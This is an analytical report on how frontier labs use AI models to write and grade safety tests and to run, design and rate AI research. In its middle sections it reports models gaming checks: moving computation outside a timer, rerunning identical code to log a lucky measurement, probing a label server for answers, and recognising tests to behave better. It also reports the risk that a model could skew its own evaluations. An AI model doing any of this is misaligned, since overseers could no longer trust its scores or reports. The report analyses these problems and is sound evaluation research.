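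Opus 4.1 first wrote scenarios, each describing the situation, the user, the tested model's instructions and how the behaviour might appear. In an invented example, a woman believes she can talk to her cat by telepathy and wants to cancel a vet appointment because the cat says it feels fine. Opus 4.1 then plays the woman for five turns, reacting to each reply. If the tested model suggests keeping the appointment, she might answer that the cat correctly predicted last week's storm.

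Finally, Opus 4.1 scores the conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. Encouraging her to cancel might score 9, and gently explaining that telepathy isn't possible might score 1. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

Gupta and colleagues released results for four behaviours and 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each combination, or 19,200 conversations in total. Opus 4.1 set up and scored all of them. Designing and generating the tests took a few days. People still chose and defined the behaviours.

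The researchers do not recommend using the tool to check whether a mathematical solution is correct or code works, because the judge may not be able to tell. For code, running tests is usually a better check.

### From single questions to simulated conversations

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., December 2022) is an early large example of model-written tests. The researchers used models to write and filter 154 sets of questions, and crowdworkers who checked the items agreed with 90–100% of the labels. In many items, the tested model had to agree or disagree with a statement, and the label recorded which answer would show the behaviour being tested, so a program could score the answers.

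A conversation has no answer key, so automating longer tests also required a model to judge them. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an "auditor" model plays the user and the environment, and a judge model scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. People write short instructions for the auditor. In one case, the instructions have it pose as a partner at a wealth management firm and create a file showing that the tested model will receive new instructions tomorrow to push risky investments on every client. The tested model can edit the file and is meant to believe that nobody is watching. If the tested model refuses or does nothing interesting, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach.

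Anthropic found in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at producing variations on one that a person had written. In 2026 it still relied on people to write the original scenarios. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the method Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview, the company ran 2,300 test sessions, two for each of about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions.

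| Tests | Who wrote the scenarios | Who played the user and tools | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues, 2022 | Models | Nobody, since most items were single questions | A program, using the labels |
| Petri, 2025 | People, sometimes with variations by models | A model | A model |
| Bloom, 2025 | A model, from a person's definition | A model | A model |
| Audit of Mythos Preview, 2026 | People | A model | A model |

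No frontier developer appears to have published the share of its tests or grades that models produce. The description of the Mythos Preview audit comes closest. It implies that models produced all the simulated user turns and grades but none of the initial scenario descriptions. Other parts of the assessment, such as expert trials and outside testing, relied more on people.

Anthropic's recent safety claims depend heavily on the Petri audit, which it reports using in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In July 2026 it said Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model to date on the audit. In September it claimed in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the new model had the best scores of any model so far, across thousands of simulated scenarios.

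Google has disclosed less about its testing than Anthropic has. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, contrasts a 150-page document from Anthropic with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. The shorter document gives outsiders less chance of finding out how much Google uses model judges, but it doesn't show that Google uses them less.

### Simulated users

A poor simulated user can spoil a test even if the judge is perfect. When Anthropic tried Gemini 2.5 Pro as Petri's auditor, Gemini confused itself with the tested model in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one badly formed tool call in about 30%. Gupta and colleagues altered a model to grow peppier as a conversation went on, then compared how well different models, acting as the simulated user, brought out this trait. With Opus 4.1 as the simulated user, the altered model scored about 6 points higher than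 the ordinary one. With GPT-5, the gap was 1 point, so a researcher who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the trait was barely there.

Simulated users also don't sound much like real ones. Anthropic compared the user messages written by Petri's auditor model with a public collection of human chats. The auditor used "curious" 233 times as often as the human users and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message, although its instructions were to imitate careless human typing. Some transcripts contained more concrete clues that the conversation was a test, such as messages dated 2024 sent to a model trained on later data.

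A tested model that recognises these clues may behave better than it would with a real user. Among the 16 models in the Bloom results, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly indicated that they thought they were being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 did so more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic had already added measures against test recognition in *Petri 2.0* (2026), along with 70 new scenarios.

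Models' ability to recognize tests makes audit scores harder to compare between generations. A new model that scores better than its predecessor may be safer or may be better at spotting the test, and auditors can't tell which from the score alone.

### Do judges favour their own output?

Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour text because they wrote it. A model showed self-preference if it rated its own summaries higher than summaries that human annotators judged equally good. All three models tested showed it, and all three could tell their own text from other text more than half the time.

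The researchers then fine-tuned the models to be better or worse at recognising their own text. Self-preference rose and fell roughly linearly with recognition. To test whether fine-tuning itself was responsible, they also fine-tuned models on other properties that might explain the link. If recognition does cause the preference, hiding the writer's name from the judge won't remove it, because the judge can identify the writer from the style.

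Later researchers have questioned how much of the measured preference is bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model compared with a much weaker one may correctly prefer its own answers every time. Suppose a model picks its own summary in 70 of 100 pairs. If people who don't know who wrote the summaries also pick the model's summary in 70 pairs, there is no sign of bias. If they pick it in 50, the model favours itself by 20 percentage points.

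*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) criticises studies that use the same models as both judges and writers. When each model judges only its rivals and itself, every judge faces a different set of opponents, so differences between judges are hard to explain.

Anthropic measured a narrower form of self-preference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by checking how much more often a model chose an option after being told the option was connected to itself. This controls for quality because the options stay the same, but it can't detect a preference for unlabelled text in a familiar style. Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test on four Claude models and also found Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Allowing Sonnet 4 to reason for longer reduced its bias, mostly because it identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. The conflict is less obvious in normal grading,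 where nobody labels the answers.

### Checks on model judges

The most direct check is to compare the judge's scores with people's. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two judges rank the same items. It equals 1 when the rankings are identical and is close to 0 when they are unrelated. With no tied scores, the formula is

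ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75.

A random sample of only 40 transcripts would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.92 around 0.86. The researchers instead selected the transcripts from across the range of scores, which makes ranking easier than it would be if most were mild cases. They had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which probably helps explain why those two models did best.

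A high correlation also doesn't rule out leniency. Suppose people give five transcripts 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and a model scores each one two points lower. The rankings are identical, so the correlation is 1, but the share scoring at least 7 falls from 60% to 20%. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed most often at the two ends, where agreement matters most for a measure based on a threshold.

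Another check uses judges from other companies. For Petri, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models, using five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as both auditors and judges. Each tested model received 111 × 5 × 5 = 2,775 scores. GPT-5 rated itself, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did, but mostly agreed with them about other companies' models. Anthropic calls this slight evidence of bias.

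Averaging over five judges reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If one judge scores its own family a point too low, the average is still 0.2 points too low. Two judges from the same company are also not fully independent. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with each other more than any other pair did. Switching to another company's judge can introduce a different error, since o4-mini was lenient towards all the models it judged.

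Researchers can also test a judge on cases where they already know the answer. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten unusual behaviours, such as flattery or defending inanimate objects, and hid those instructions from the judge. Bloom gave clearly higher scores to the altered model than to the ordinary one for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. Bloom can therefore detect strong behaviour that was induced deliberately, but a fault that emerges by accident in training may be subtler.

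### Claude testing Claude

These checks matter most when a company uses a model's grades to support a claim about that model or its close relatives. In Bloom's self-preference test, for example, Opus 4.1 was both the evaluator and one of the four models tested.

Claude also graded the open-ended coding sessions behind Anthropic's reported success rate, which rose from about 26% to 76% in six months. The correction formula for code classifiers applies here, with s as the share of successful sessions that the judge passes and f as the share of failed sessions that it passes. When s and f stay constant, a change in the true success rate changes the measured rate by (s − f) times as much. Because s − f can't exceed 1, a judge that is equally lenient throughout can make the 76% too high but can't exaggerate the rise.

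The measured rise would overstate the real one if the judge became more lenient towards newer models, perhaps because they write more convincing reports of unfinished work. Suppose the judge passes every real success, but wrongly passes 5% of failures at the start and 50% at the end. The true rate then rises from (0.26 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95, or 22%, to (0.76 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 52%. That rise of 30 points, instead of the measured 50, would still be a large improvement. The judge also has some human evidence, because it can see whether the user had to correct the agent.

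Other measures lack even that check. Claude also judged whether a model or a researcher had proposed the better next step in an investigation, and it supplied the ratings behind the figure that Claude "leads" 26% of AI research.

Using AI feedback in training can make the problem worse. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 partly with reinforcement learning from AI feedback. If the model that gives feedback during training and the model that grades the result miss the same kind of error, training won't correct it and testing won't find it. High agreement between the two models would then be misleading.

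According to the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic's published report on the model's tests, staff also used the model extensively, through Claude Code, to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such access to influence measurements of its own capabilities. It also warns that as deadlines tighten, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

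Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It argued that its current training is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and that it had found no evidence of them in this model. The second argument is partly circular, because some of the tests behind that finding presumably ran on the software the model had helped debug. A model could also distort results by mistake, for example by loosening a test's pass condition to stop it from crashing, which would raise the score. A developer could reduce both risks by having an older model do the debugging and a person review every change to the scoring code.

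Outside testers offer a more independent check. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security. But outside testers may also use the developer's methods. When the institute tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it used an early version of Anthropic's Petri, among other tools.

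## Experiments run, designed and chosen by AI

Making a better model involves choosing research questions, designing experiments that could answer them, and running those experiments. Models can run experiments that someone else has specified, and they can design successful ones when a program scores every attempt. There is much less evidence that they can choose what to study.

### Speeding up training code

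Each time Anthropic releases a Claude model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic sets the goal and the measure in advance, so the test covers little beyond carrying out experiments. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

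The system cards for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 5 give results for other models. The later card adds a harder version that starts from already optimised code.

| Model | Speedup, original test | Speedup, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | about 3× | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34× | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.9× | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7× | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.6× | 8.4× |
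| Claude Opus 5 | 68.5× | 14.2× |

Anthropic warns that these figures are not real-world training speedups, because they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If the starting code takes 60 minutes, 50 of them wasted by careless programming, cutting the time to one minute makes it 60 times faster. If the starting code has already been tidied and takes 10 minutes, the same final code is only 10 times faster. This is probably why Mythos 5 scored 8.4 on the harder version and 69.6 on the original.

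Expressing speedups as multiples makes the gap between the model and the person look larger than the difference in time saved. If the original code takes 52 minutes, the person's fourfold speedup cuts that to 13 minutes, saving 39, and Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup cuts it to one minute, saving 51. Anthropic considers comparisons between models, and between a model and a person on the same task, more informative than the size of any one speedup.

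A model can also cheat on a fixed measure. In some runs of this test, Mythos Preview moved the calculation into a function outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured only how long the program took to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded those runs. In a separate optimisation job, the same model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which repeated identical code in search of a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best when the typical time was about 7.58, an apparent gain of 1.4%, though the code had not changed.

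### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

Google has reported a speedup on a frontier model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that uses Gemini models to search for better algorithms. The system keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to the problem. A language model modifies some of the better programs, an evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

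AlphaEvolve found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication in Gemini's architecture into smaller ones. This made the multiplication 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Making the routine 1.23 times as fast shortened training by only 1% because the routine takes up a small share of training time. By Amdahl's law, if that share is p, the saving is p × (1 − 1/1.23), or 0.187p, so a 1% saving means that p is about 5%. Even if the routine took no time, training would be only about 5% shorter.

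A 1% saving in time would be worth $1 million on a hypothetical $100 million run, if cost is proportional to time. AlphaEvolve also reduced the work of optimising such routines from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. A scheduling rule it discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. It also reports that in two days AlphaEvolve found better rules for managing cache memory, while similar work had previously taken people months. There is no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% remains the only published effect.

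People still decide what AlphaEvolve should optimise. The user typically supplies the evaluator, a description of the problem and a simple starting program. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), subject experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. Comparing days of automated experiments with weeks of human work can leave out this preparation.

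### Agents that design experiments

In April 2026 Anthropic published what it called the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from end to end. The project was on weak-to-strong supervision, a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. A small model acts as the supervisor and labels training examples, often wrongly. The aim is to train a larger model on those labels so that it performs nearly as well as if they had been correct.

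Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak supervisor's score, C is the strong model's score after training on correct labels, and S is the strong model's score after training on the weak supervisor's labels with the method being tested. If W is 60% and C is 80%, a method that reaches 64.6% recovers 0.23 of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4% recovers 0.97.

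The main task was to predict which of two chat replies was better. Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered a fraction of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 hours and costing about $18,000 in computing and model use.

The agents proposed hypotheses, wrote the code, ran the experiments and posted their findings to a shared forum. One of their methods, which recovered 0.75, checked how well each weak label fitted the way the strong model already grouped similar examples, then trained on the half that fitted best. Wen and colleagues call this idea alien and say they had expected many of the agents' successful directions to fail.

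People chose the problem and the measure, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without those directions the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the two researchers. Prescribing a step-by-step workflow also made the results worse.

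The comparison between 0.97 and 0.23 has two weaknesses. The human researchers were tuning existing methods, so their result doesn't show what they could have invented. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked to the server that held the correct labels. Some changed one uncertain answer and resubmitted to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But even agents that didn't do this could keep whatever happened to score well on the test data, so the test was no longer fully independent.

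Tests on other tasks avoid some of this problem. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code.

One of the top methods also failed to transfer to a production model. When Wen and colleagues adapted it to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training infrastructure, their best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They tried only one idea, and they suspect that their way of extracting the model's preferences was too crude. The 97% therefore applies to one dataset and two small open models. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem that is unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success.

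### Agents and 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) extended this approach to ten unwanted behaviours, such as deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each behaviour, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

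The agents tried to raise a score that combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these percentages. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 17%, the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02, while the ordinary average would be 34%, so an agent gains little by ignoring one benchmark. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's scores on mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

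For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times the size of those the agents had worked on. This is stronger evidence of generalisation than the April study gave, though the larger models were far smaller than a frontier model.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

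Unlike the researchers, the agents could revise their ideas after seeing each score. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. For this reason, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

They also note that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average, since the largest of 150 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. There were four human ideas per behaviour on average, and with the same error the best of four would be about 2 points too high. Chen and colleagues tested each human idea with three training runs, which would reduce the human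 bias further. The agents' upward bias could explain a narrow win, but not a large one.

Agents cost much less per hour than people, but they work many more hours. Chen and colleagues put an agent's model use at about $4 an hour and paid their human researchers $150. In the April study, the agents cost $18,000, including computing. If the two human researchers worked eight hours a day for seven days at $150 an hour, their time cost $16,800. Since these costs are close, the agents' main advantage in that study was a better result with much less of a person's time.

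Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed similarly, and the researchers suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced people. The agents still depended on published human research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an existing technique. When the researchers removed the literature review, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once.

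One experiment comes close to a model helping to build its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, which covers only ten behaviours. It could only create training data, and people had chosen both the behaviours and the training method.

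### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested whether Claude can make some of a researcher's decisions. It took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating a problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took an unhelpful direction. Different models were given only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another Claude model, which was also given the rest of the session, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

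Across 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64% of the time. Each percentage has a margin of error of more than 8 points, but the comparison between the models is somewhat more reliable because both were tested on the same moments.

Comparing a model with a researcher only at moments picked because the researcher chose badly would make an equally good model look far better. Suppose each chooses well 80% of the time, independently, and the judge splits ties evenly. The model should then win half of all comparisons. But when the researcher chose badly, the model wins 80% outright and half of the other 20%, which are ties, for a total of 90%. When the researcher chose well, the model can only tie or lose, so it wins 40%.

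Anthropic addresses this by repeating the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. There, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a fraction e of a researcher's decisions are like the first sample and the rest are like the second, Mythos Preview's overall win rate is

0.64e + 0.20(1 − e)

If the researcher chooses badly at 10% of moments (e = 10%), the model wins 24% of the time. At e = 50% it wins 42% of the time, and it wins half the time only at e = 68%. This calculation assumes that the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic gives it for its models in general. Many real decisions will also fall between the two samples.

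A model that would do worse than the researcher overall can still give a useful second opinion, if the researcher can tell when to follow it. The test can't measure whether the models are useful in this way, because nobody carried out their suggestions to see the results. The judge may also be biased towards the models' suggestions, because it is another Claude model.

The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement, since both models were tested on the same moments. But it measures only the choice of the next step in an investigation a researcher had already begun. Choosing a good next test for a crashing training run is a much smaller decision than choosing which problem a team should spend its computing budget on.

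### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions whose answers no program could score. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One paper concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked how to detect when tabular data no longer resembles what a model was built to handle.

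An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 in model credits and access to rented chips. The original authors supplied the question without hinting at promising approaches, then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The organisers fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts. The original authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

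Both groups of authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

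The agents had AI reviewers read their drafts, but the feedback did not help much. The reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents also finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

There are reasons to discount this result. It covers only two papers, and the graders, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. The original authors had spent months on their research, compared with six days for the agents. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But in a survey before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could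 not fix, so the team did not simply find the failures it expected.

A weakness in one particular model is also unlikely to explain the results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program. Sol found a better dataset, but again ran experiments too small to support a conclusion and made no new contribution. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Stronger models may do better, and the team plans to repeat the experiment with some of them.

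OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this does not appear in the model's 81-page system card. The claim is still compatible with their result, because post-training usually comes with benchmarks that an agent can use to check whether a change has worked.

Much therefore depends on what share of AI development has such a score. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Major new ideas arrive years apart, and agents can run so many experiments that quantity might make up for weaker judgement. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

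The opposing argument is that answers to some important questions can't be scored reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI research on such questions could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The two rejected papers were obviously weak to experts, but the same faults would be harder to catch in a more persuasive paper.

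The number of experiments AI can run also depends on how much compute each one needs. In the August study, 150 tests of half an hour each took about 75 chip-hours per behaviour. If each test instead needed 1,000 chips for a day, as a test on a much larger model might, the same search would take 3.6 million chip-hours. A developer could then run only a few of the 150, and someone would have to choose them well.

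## Ratings of how much AI research is led by AI

The experiments above show what models can do on chosen problems, not how much of a company's everyday research they do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduces a prototype measure of that share, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The figure that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development comes from this paper.

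### From Slack messages to a percentage

To establish what its researchers and engineers do, Anthropic sampled its work records from July 2026, including Slack messages and other documents, and drew up about 15,000 tasks, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company grouped the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail. The finest level has 378 categories, with about 40 tasks in each. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned a level on Epoch AI's scale, from AL0 to AL5.

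Anthropic built the list of tasks from its own records, so the list should include work that an outsider would not think of. However, it covers only one company in one month.

The result depends on how finely the list divides the work. Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts might be automated at very different times. Suppose that when a training run crashes, an agent finds the fault and writes the fix alone, and a person decides whether to restart. Counted as one task, this repair might rate AL3, which adds nothing to the AL4 share. Counted as three, it might rate AL4, AL4 and AL0, so two of the three tasks are at AL4.

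The phrase "26% of AI R&D work" could also mean a share of categories, tasks or hours. For example, a team might spend a month on 100 bug fixes of one hour each, 10 experiments of 20 hours each, and one planning decision that takes 100 hours. If Claude led only the bug fixes, it would lead 33% of the categories, 90% of the tasks and 25% of the hours.

### One job at six levels

The invented example below applies the six levels to one task, looking after a training run. In it, the loss (the quantity training is meant to reduce) suddenly jumps because corrupted text got into the data.

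| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| AL0 | An engineer notices the jump, finds the bad text and restarts the run from a saved copy, without using AI. |
| AL1 | The engineer does the same, but asks a chatbot what one error message means. |
| AL2 | A model writes a script that charts the loss for each data source. The engineer checks the script, reads the chart and finds the bad text. |
| AL3 | The engineer tells an agent to check the chips, then the settings, then the data. The agent does each check, and the engineer works out the cause and puts the fix together. |
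| AL4 | The engineer asks an agent to find out why the loss jumped and fix it. The agent finds the bad text, removes it and tests the result. The engineer approves the restart. |
| AL5 | An agent notices the jump, fixes the data and restarts the run. Nobody asks it to or approves the result. |

The 26% figure depends on the boundary between AL3 and AL4, where the model starts connecting the steps itself. That boundary isn't sharp, because an engineer who makes one broad request and then sends six corrections could be either directing the agent closely or just supervising it.

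At the next boundary, the records show the same approval whether an engineer studied a fix or approved it unread, though the second case is close to AL5. Anthropic's staff can't watch everything its agents do. Mint reports that the company's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 on to people. The system looks for dangerous behaviour, and engineers may check the quality of the work separately, but the figures suggest that "a person supervises" can mean very little supervision of any single step.

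### The results for August 2026

Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. By subtraction, at least 64% was at AL3.

Press reports sometimes blur how these figures overlap. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reports that Claude leads 26% of the work and also collaborates on about 90%. The 90% includes the 26%, since separate shares would add up to 116%.

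In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code, yet in February Claude led less than 1% of the work. If both figures are roughly right, agents were writing most of the code while people still decided what each piece should do and how the pieces fit together.

Recursive self-improvement might not require AL5 on every task. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo that summarises key takeaways, which AI systems might not need to do if they could communicate in other ways. But if AI led 95% of tasks and people still had to choose which large training run to pay for, that choice could hold up everything else.

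### How a steady rise can look like a jump

Because a rating scale divides gradual change into steps, a small rise in AI involvement can greatly increase the share of tasks at a given level. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks with exact scores for AI involvement, scores from 4.0 to just below 5.0 count as AL4. One task scores 4.2, 25 score 3.9, and the other 74 score between 3.0 and 3.5. If every score rises by 0.1, the share at AL4 goes from 1% to 26%.

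That example puts an unlikely number of tasks just below the line. In a more natural one, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level. If m is the average score,

share at AL4 or above = 1 − Φ((4 − m) / 0.5)

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Replacing the 4 with a 3 gives the share at AL3 or above. Suppose the average starts at 2.84 in February and rises by 0.14 every month.

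| Month | Average score | Share at AL3 or above | Share at AL4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 2.84 | 37% | 1% |
| March | 2.98 | 48% | 2% |
| April | 3.12 | 59% | 4% |
| May | 3.26 | 70% | 7% |
| June | 3.40 | 79% | 12% |
| July | 3.54 | 86% | 18% |
| August | 3.68 | 91% | 26% |

The final row matches Anthropic's two results for August, although the average has risen by less than one level in six months. The share at AL4 gains one point in the first month and eight in the last, so it seems to accelerate even though the underlying rate of change is constant. Many other distributions would fit the same published figures, including some in which the work changed abruptly.

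A smooth change can still matter, because once an agent can join the steps together without supervision, an engineer can start several jobs at once. But the 26-fold increase from 1% is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving, and extending the curve would be a poor way to predict it. The absence of AL5 work is just as hard to interpret. Less than 1% of the work was at AL4 in February, which gave little indication of how much was close to that level.

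### Errors in the ratings

If Claude had wrongly rated, say, 5% of all lower-level work as AL4, the February share could not have been below 1%. A fixed error rate of this kind therefore explains almost none of the rise, provided that the same judge rated both months.

Errors near the boundary are a bigger problem, because model judges are biased and more work was probably near the boundary in August. Suppose the judge rounds up any task within 0.1 of AL4. In the bell-curve example, this adds 0.7 percentage points to the February share but about 7 to the August share, so the rise looks larger than it was even though the judge's bias is the same in both months.

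Some work also goes unrecorded, such as conversations, whiteboard sketches and private thinking. People probably lead most of it. If a fifth of all work leaves no record and Claude leads none of it, the true AL4 share is 0.8 × 26%, or about 21%. The true share could instead be higher than 26% if staff give agents small jobs that they never mention to anyone.

New tasks can raise the AL4 share even if nobody does the old ones differently. Suppose one of 100 tasks is at AL4 and, because agents are cheap, staff create 34 more for Claude to lead, such as nightly reports that nobody had time to write before. Claude then leads 35 of 134 tasks, and the AL4 share rises from 1% to 26%. Grouping tasks into categories with fixed weights reduces this effect, because adding more nightly reports doesn't change the weight of their category.

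The date of the task list matters for the same reason. According to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic's chart of the index starts in August 2025. The tasks came from July 2026. If Anthropic rated the earlier months against the July list, it left out work that people did in 2025 and have since dropped. Economists have the same problem with price indexes, because measured inflation depends on whether they price this year's shopping basket or last year's.

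### Who could check the index

Campbell reports that Anthropic believes any frontier developer could reproduce the index and have third parties validate it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges two obstacles: developers have no standard method, and using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Without a standard method, two developers could follow Anthropic's general approach and still get very different shares, because each would choose how to divide and weight its own work.

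Checking the judge would be easier, because outsiders with access to the records could rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. With 300 tasks, they could estimate the AL4 share to within about 5 percentage points, if they agreed on where AL4 begins. A sample from Anthropic's list would not reveal work missing from it, so they would also need to ask staff what they had worked on.

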